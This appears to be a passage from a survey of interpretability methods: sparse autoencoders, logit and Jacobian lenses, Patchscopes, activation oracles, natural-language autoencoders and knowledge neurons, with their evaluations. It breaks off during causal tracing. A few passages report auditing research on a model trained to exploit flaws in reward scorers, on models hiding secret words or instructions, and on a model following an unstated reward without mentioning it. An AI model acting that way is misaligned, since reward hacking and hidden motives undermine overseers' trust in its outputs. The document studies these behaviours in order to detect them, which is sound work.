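Researchers can find out what a neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, but this is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to automate this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the 20 texts out of 50,000 that activated the neuron most, along with the neuron's activity at each token, and wrote a short description such as "days of the week". A second copy of GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activity at each token. The description's score is the correlation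 between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

Most descriptions scored poorly. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting in its summary of the work.

Even the highest-scoring descriptions were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that matched its description, and only 50% of the examples that activated it matched the description. One "days of the week" neuron responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". The score misses such errors because it uses only ten texts per neuron, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron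 responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake affects the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001".

The same study swapped the activity of single neurons between prompts such as "The year after 2003 is". It found no evidence that the neurons affected the answers in the way their descriptions implied. This result is weaker evidence against the descriptions than the errors are, because if a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one may barely affect its output.

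### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain this with the superposition hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being about baseball) than it has neurons by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

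Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, representing them as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

This works only for features that are rarely active. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the dot products are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, each has a dot product of 0.19 and the inactive feature between them has 0.62, so the same procedure leaves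 only the inactive feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states that there must be far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

Under superposition, directions should be easier to describe than neurons. Bills and colleagues found some support for this when they searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions with high scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions averaged 0.718 and the layer's neurons 0.147, though the search had optimised the directions for this score. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

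### Clusters of hidden states

Another way to look beyond single neurons is to group similar hidden states. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, took about 210,000 tokens from news articles and sorted the tokens' last-layer states into 1,000 clusters by repeatedly merging similar groups. Annotators examined 279 clusters and judged 243 (87%) meaningful.

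Many clusters differed from standard linguistic categories. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, where a match required at least 90% of a cluster's words to have the same tag. Decimal numbers, for example, formed one cluster for percentages and another for sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", even where the sentence did not indicate anyone's sex.

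Clustering assigns each hidden state to one group at each level of detail. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each state is a sum of many features, and separating them requires a different method.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train it on many states from one place in a frozen language model. Its encoder turns a state $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, the sparse code:

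$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

In the basic design, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i z_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the learned direction of dictionary entry $i$, and $z_i$ is how active that entry is. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, $h$ has 2,304 numbers and $z$ has 73,728, of which about 160 are active for an average token.

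Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many hidden states:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state. With that term alone, the SAE could use thousands of entries at once in combinations with no clear meaning. The second term penalises the total activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Each $v_i$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening $v_i$ to compensate. Neither term rewards an entry for matching a human concept or for affecting the model's output.

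The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose a state equals 3 times one entry's direction, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(3 - z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 2.5$ rather than at the true value of 3. Newer designs therefore limit the number of active entries in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ most active entries for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and sets any activity below it to zero.

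### Labelling an entry and testing the label

The entries have no names at first, so a language model reads the texts that activate an entry most and writes a label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to test the label. In simulation, a language model predicts the entry's activity from the label, as in the work on GPT-2 XL. Detection and fuzzing take less computation. In detection, the model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the entry. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the entry.

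These tests can favour labels that are too broad, as the neuron scores did. If an entry responds only to baseball and its label is "sport", the label will score well on random texts, because few of them are about other sports.

A label may predict when an entry is active but still describe something the model doesn't use, so Barez and colleagues recommend checking labels with interventions. Switching the entry off should remove the concept from the model's output, switching it on should produce the concept, and neither should change much else.

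### Evidence that the entries are useful

Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted millions of features. According to Barez and colleagues, many of these features come much closer to having a single meaning than neurons do, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour.

In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of sentences in which one subject needs "is" and the other "are". They used an SAE with 131,072 entries on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B to transfer the activity of 12 entries from one sentence to the other. The model switched to the other verb in 175 of 304 cases. The researchers had chosen the 12 entries for their effect on other sentences, so the result shows that such entries exist but doesn't show that a typical entry has a comparable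 effect.

If researchers already know which concept they want to study, they can train a probe for it instead of using an SAE, and SAEs have given disappointing results in this setting. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and others), as part of the evidence that SAEs generalise poorly. It also cites a March 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after negative results on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues suggest using SAEs to explore what a model represents, and probes or other supervised methods to study a concept chosen in advance.

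### SAEs on random transformers

Good labels are weak evidence of learned concepts if they also fit networks that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 entries from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing. The random copies had a lower AUROC than the trained models at the smallest sizes, but the scores overlapped at the largest size.

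Scores fell almost to chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the SAEs, like the probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, relied on the recognisable vector each word keeps in a random network. An entry can then respond to a single word such as "terrible", and a label naming that word is accurate.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, entries at every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The SAEs therefore found something different in the trained models that the label scores did not measure.

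### Dictionaries that change with seed and size

Two SAEs trained on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the entries stay the same when only the random seed changes. Frequently active entries with a clear meaning tend to be more stable than rarely active ones.

The concepts an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. An entry that responds to "bank" in a small SAE may split in a larger one into separate entries for investment banks and river banks. Sometimes the new entries just detect particular words. A general entry can also fail to respond to some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. For example, an entry for words starting with "s" may be inactive on "short" because a separate entry for "short" includes part of the general entry's direction. Training encourages this because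 it penalises activating two entries more than activating one. Anyone using the general entry to detect words starting with "s" would then miss "short".

An SAE therefore gives one decomposition of the hidden states, and others may reconstruct them equally well. A claim that a model has a feature for a concept is stronger if the feature appears in several dictionaries.

### SAEs with random components

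Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data, in which each state was a sparse sum of known directions. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the states but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, did well here but had no such advantage on real hidden states. The artificial features occurred independently, which should have made them easier to find than real ones.

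The researchers then turned to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where the true features are unknown. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random or nearly so, using three tests:

- **Interpretability.** GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 entries and used each label to judge which of 100 texts activated the entry. Half of the texts did.
- **Sparse probing.** A probe used the single most informative entry to classify texts, for example by sentiment or topic.
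- **Causal editing.** The researchers transferred entries from one subject to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

The best random baselines scored close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the three baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

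| Version | What stays random | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | The directions | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions, which can move only slightly | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern of activity | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came closest in probing but did badly in editing. Its editing score of 0.55 is poor because an edit that changed nothing would preserve all the other facts and should score about 0.5. On layer 19, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the editing test could hardly distinguish them. Across all layers and models, with three runs per version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

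The soft-frozen decoder also leaves considerable room for learning, because its directions only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A stricter version, with a minimum of 0.95, is more convincing. It allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to a perpendicular feature, yet it still scored 0.64 in probing and 0.68 in editing.

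Korznikov and colleagues conclude their paper (revised November 2026) by describing these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. That seems right for the tests on real models. The tests on artificial data give stronger evidence against the SAEs themselves, because most designs failed to find directions that were known to be in the data.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

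Some recent work tries to make the entries more reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an entry that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varying the dictionary size and $k$, the number of entries kept. For rare entries, this rate fell on average from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 49.7% at $k = 128$, although the SAEs with the larger $k$ rebuilt the hidden states more accurately. Dictionary size made little difference.

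With a larger $k$, more entries are close to the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them below it. The researchers therefore added a training term for entries that are active on the original text, which keeps them ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the figure for rare entries by 8.8 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy in rebuilding the states. A perfect score would not be desirable, because an entry for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

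Interventions on entries also need better controls. The same dictionary can rebuild a state equally well with different amounts of each entry, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether this affects their results for "is" and "are". They recalculated the activity of the entries with another method and scaled the change to the same overall size as the original. Of the 175 switches, 11 disappeared, and one new switch appeared. When they instead scaled the change to have the same overall effect on the model's output probabilities, all 304 results matched the originals. This scaling uses the output that the experiment is meant to explain, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. Studies that compare interventions on SAE entries should therefore report how they matched the strength of the interventions.

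A more radical approach changes the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work that fine-tunes a model together with its SAE while keeping the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular. Each hidden state then has a unique sparse description, which makes the features easier to recover reliably. But the dictionary describes the fine-tuned model, and the original may represent the same concepts differently.

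## Translating hidden states into words

A probe gives one label from a fixed set, and someone has to label the entries of a sparse autoencoder before a reader can interpret them. Other methods turn a hidden state directly into words. The simplest use the model's own output matrix, which converts the last hidden state into a score for each token.

### The logit lens

In August 2020, a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist applied the output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. This method, the logit lens, computes

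$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling before that matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer, as if the model had stopped there.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the list of words decoded from the hidden state at the last token is unlikely to include a sensible answer in the first few layers. "Paris" should move up the list once attention has brought information about France to that position. After the last layer, the list is the model's prediction.

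The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the state, but less so near the start. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the early readouts are unreliable, that the lens is biased towards some tokens, and that it fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

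### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens first passes the state through a learned map, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, with a separate matrix and constant for each layer. Training adjusts the map until the readout matches the model's final prediction. This corrects for the change of coordinates, but it can hide intermediate steps. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page gives the example "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", which a Qwen model answers correctly without writing out its reasoning. A useful lens might show "spider" in the middle layers. But if a state that represents "spider" usually leads to the answer "eight", the tuned lens can learn to translate it straight into "eight". Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead like this.

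Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a hidden state affects the final layer. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two states. It depends on the prompt, so they average it over a thousand prompts, over positions $t$ in the text, and over the same and later positions $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

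Suppose each hidden state consisted of two numbers, the output matrix used the first as the score for "Paris", and the later layers swapped the two. An intermediate state of (0,1) would lead to "Paris". The logit lens would give "Paris" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens would first turn the state into (1,0) and give it a score of 1. If the later layers changed nothing, $J_\ell$ would be the identity matrix and the two lenses would agree.

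In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top tokens went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. In the last few layers, they switched to the rest of "crookedly".

The team also tested whether the lens directions affect what the model reports. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the direction for its choice ("Soccer") with the direction for another ("Rugby"). The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. However, a few lens directions together never accounted for more than 10% of a hidden state's variation, so most of the state remains untranslated. The basic lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its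 readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. According to *U-Space* (2026), a variant called the R-Lens reads early layers more cleanly.

It is unclear how widely the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are far smaller and older than Claude, but researchers should still compare the lenses on the model they want to study. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, predicts that the lens will be useful for tasks such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but limited.

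Lens readouts need a baseline too, because a long list of tokens will contain some relevant words by chance. *Silent Dissent* (2026) counts how often a name appears among the top 100 tokens and subtracts the rate for a control name.

### Patchscopes

A lens produces only a list of tokens. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get whole phrases by letting the model continue from the hidden state. To test whether the state at "France" gives access to the capital, for example, a researcher would:

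1. Run the model on a sentence such as "France won the match" and save the state at "France" after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, such as "The capital of X is".
3. Overwrite the state at "X" with the saved one, at a chosen layer.
4. Let the model continue the text.

This is activation patching with a second prompt designed to bring out particular information. The researcher can also insert the state into a different model, after mapping it to that model's coordinates if necessary.

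Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a description to follow the hidden state of the last token of "Alexander the Great" through a model's layers. The descriptions were of Great Britain at first, then the Great Depression, and Alexander only in later layers. Their method, Patchscopes, needs no training data. On twelve tasks that involved extracting facts or common-sense attributes, it significantly outperformed trained probes on six and did about as well on five.

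Suppose the model answers "Paris" in step 4. The saved state may have contained "Paris", or it may have contained only "France", with the later layers recalling the capital during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the information can be decoded from the state with help from the later layers. A linear probe can add far less knowledge of its own.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

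An ordinary language model isn't trained to describe a hidden state inserted into it, so later researchers trained models to do this. I call such a model a verbaliser, and the model that produced the state the target model. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a copy of the target model to answer open-ended questions about the target's activations. To create the training data, they put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a conversation and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then trained the verbaliser to answer the questions from the target's activations.

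Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They combined Pan and colleagues' data with seven classification tasks, rewritten as yes-or-no questions, and a task that needs no labels, predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Their verbalisers, called activation oracles, receive a prompt with a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, the researchers add the activation $v_i$ to the state $h_i$ at its placeholder:

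$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the state already there, whichever layer it came from.

The main tests used target models with secrets. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best prompting-only method in two of three such tasks.

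Activation oracles often give vague or invented answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspected that the original questions encouraged guessing, because many of the answers were hard to find in the activations. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask questions about the second part, which had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The new questions alone raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Combining them with more layers, text generated by the target model and stronger insertion raised it to 0.435.

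### Descriptions that must rebuild the hidden state

Question-and-answer training requires researchers to know the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. A verbaliser writes a description $z$ of the state $h$, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training minimises

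$$L = \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

averaged over many states. As in a sparse autoencoder, the aim is accurate rebuilding, but the code is a few paragraphs of text. Both models first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. At that stage, the rebuilt states typically explain 30 to 40% of the variation in the originals. Further training raises this to 60 to 80%.

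The loss does not require the description to be true. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the initial summaries with deliberately false ones. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal one, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training.

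The false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that may have been enough. When the researchers trained an autoencoder using only the paragraph about the last word, it explained 67% of the variation. The study used a small model and little training data. It cites accuracy figures for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 of 64% for claims about a text's theme, but only 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

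### Withholding the activations

A fluent answer about a hidden state can come from the state itself, the text the target model was reading, or the verbaliser's own knowledge. To test whether the activations were needed, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave an ordinary copy of the model only the original text and the question, and compared its answers with the verbalisers'. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both target and verbaliser.

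| Fact requested | LatentQA method | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.38** | **0.64** |

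The LatentQA method did no better on average than a model that never received the activations. Patchscopes did worse, even though an answer counted as correct if inserting the state at any of the model's layers produced it. With a single source layer and a single insertion layer, the Patchscopes average fell to about 0.12.

The LatentQA verbaliser still needed the activations to know which country or athlete the question was about, but it may have used them only to recover the text. Li and colleagues showed that this was possible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model that received only the reconstructed text also averaged 0.64. A good score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a verbaliser has found anything the target model added to its input.

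### Facts that only the target model knows

A stricter test uses facts that appear neither in the prompt nor in the verbaliser's training. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food, a sport and other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names, the LatentQA verbaliser identified 72% of the countries correctly. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it identified 3% of the countries and no more than 8% of any other attribute. When they invented the attributes too, it scored zero.

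They also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser had learned facts about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful translation would contain none of those facts, but the verbaliser gave the "correct" attribute in 12 to 45% of cases. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own set of people. They trained their oracles only on the original models, so the training included none of the new facts. Accuracy averaged about 14% for the three open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles evidently extracted some information from the activations, but the target models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. Part of the gap may arise because the facts are hard to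 decode from a prompt that contains just a name, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related data set.

The secret-word test is good evidence for the same reason, because the oracle had not learned the secret. An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on made-up documents about a fictional research paper. The paper supposedly described flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, and the model then learned to exploit most of those flaws. Descriptions from the autoencoder sometimes named the paper and helped an auditing agent identify the cause of the behaviour. But the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so the information about the paper could have come from the verbaliser's own weights. The descriptions are therefore weak evidence that the paper was represented in a particular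 hidden state, though this may not matter to an auditor.

Using a different model as the verbaliser would remove this overlap, but current methods work poorly across models. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was at most 0.20 on any of the six kinds of fact in the table. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise found that models explain their own internals better than other models do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage is not a sign of introspection, because another model has to learn the coordinates that the original model already uses. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalisers on questions that the two models answer differently, which resembles the control that Ashuach and colleagues used for probes.

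### Editing a description and comparing simpler methods

Interventions can test a description without a list of known facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. Because the edit did not name the output it produced, this is better evidence than inserting the desired answer would be. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate in the public version of the model.

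A verbaliser should outperform simpler ways of getting the same answer. Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original activation oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the final token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was better than asking Qwen3-8B with the full text. Repeating a question can filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left 19.4% of the cases.

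The extra flexibility of oracles has not yet helped with narrow questions. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on specific tasks about models' written reasoning, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

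## Locating the components that store a fact

Even a perfect translation of a hidden state would not show which weights store a fact. Researchers have mostly looked for those weights in the MLP blocks.

### MLP blocks as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the idea that an MLP block works as a memory, with the rows $k_i$ of its first matrix as keys and the columns $v_i$ of its second as values. For an input vector $x$, and leaving out the constants, the block's output is

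$$m(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

In the simplest case, one neuron's key would match only prompts about the capital of France, and its value would raise the logit of "Paris". But the equation describes every MLP block of the original design, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that the keys and values mean anything.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, 160 of the model's 65,536, and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the sentence beginnings.

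In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. One neuron in layer 1, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns based on meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one neuron responded to text about television shows. The patterns based on meaning are better evidence of learning, because a neuron with random weights can also respond to a particular word.

To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with hidden states. They compared the top token with the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so some neurons do link a pattern to its next word, though most showed no such link in this test.

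The model also combined many neurons at once, unlike a memory with one neuron per fact. A typical input activated 10 to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top token differed from every individual neuron's top token. The patterns were mostly topics and turns of phrase, so the study supports the idea that MLP blocks store associations but provides little evidence about facts such as (France, capital, Paris).

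If *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is right, researchers lose less interpretability than they might expect by studying a model's existing neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts. They gave BERT a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and examined the MLP neurons at the blank. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when a researcher sets one neuron's activity to $w$, and let $\bar w$ be the neuron's normal activity on that prompt. The neuron's attribution score is

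$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

This method, called integrated gradients, raises the neuron's activity from zero to its normal level and adds up the resulting changes in probability. The sum is an integral, which Dai and colleagues approximated with 20 steps. For a single neuron, the exact integral is $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching the neuron off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron off, the neuron's score is 0.15.

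A neuron might score highly because it responds to the prompt's wording or grammar. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine paraphrases of each relation. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, and then kept only those selected in more than 70% of the paraphrases. They adjusted this 70% threshold for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact, but the researchers chose the range in advance, so this figure isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

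The table compares these knowledge neurons with neurons that passed the same filter on the basis of their activity alone.

| Measure | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons switched off | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, activity doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
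| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The first row is weak evidence, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Doubling the neurons' activity is a better test, since the selection did not use it. The third row suggests that some of these neurons are tied to a relation more than to a single fact. Two facts about capitals, for instance, would on average share more than one of their four neurons.

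Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activity on text from the web. It averaged 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the object and the object was blanked out, and 0.019 when the text contained the subject and a random word was blanked out. But because the missing word differed between the two conditions, a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context would be more active in the first, even if it had nothing to do with capitals. Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, where one would expect to find neurons that promote particular words. However, the two neurons for Dublin were most active on sentences that called it Ireland's capital, and much less active on some that just mentioned both places.

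### Finding grammar with the same method

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences in which "this" or "that" must go with a singular noun and "these" or "those" with a plural one. In BERT, the search found one neuron for 93% of the noun pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". It found a different neuron for every pair with "these" or "those". It never found the first neuron for the plural words or the second for the singular ones. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical number was about as localised as facts, and its neurons were in the same top layers.

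Switching off the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words, including some not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but does not have to (as in "scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to reflect word co-occurrence more closely than the grammatical rule.

Switching off the neurons also changed few of BERT's choices. It still chose the correct word in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%, and the drop was smaller in three similar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer only 1.7 to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and data set. Methods that edit MLP weights can be more reliable, but the changes often don't carry over to related statements. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the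 capital of Canada, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, which they do not count as knowledge. Their results are good evidence that the search finds neurons that promote certain words, whether because of a fact, a grammatical rule or a habit of usage, but weaker evidence that MLP blocks do not store facts. If a model spreads each fact over many neurons, switching off a few should have little effect, and a search tuned to return two to five neurons will miss the rest.

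### Causal tracing in three runs

The search for knowledge neurons considers only the blank, where BERT gives its answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched all the layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Their method, causal tracing, starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and runs it three times:

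1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every hidden state and records the probability of "Seattle", $P$.
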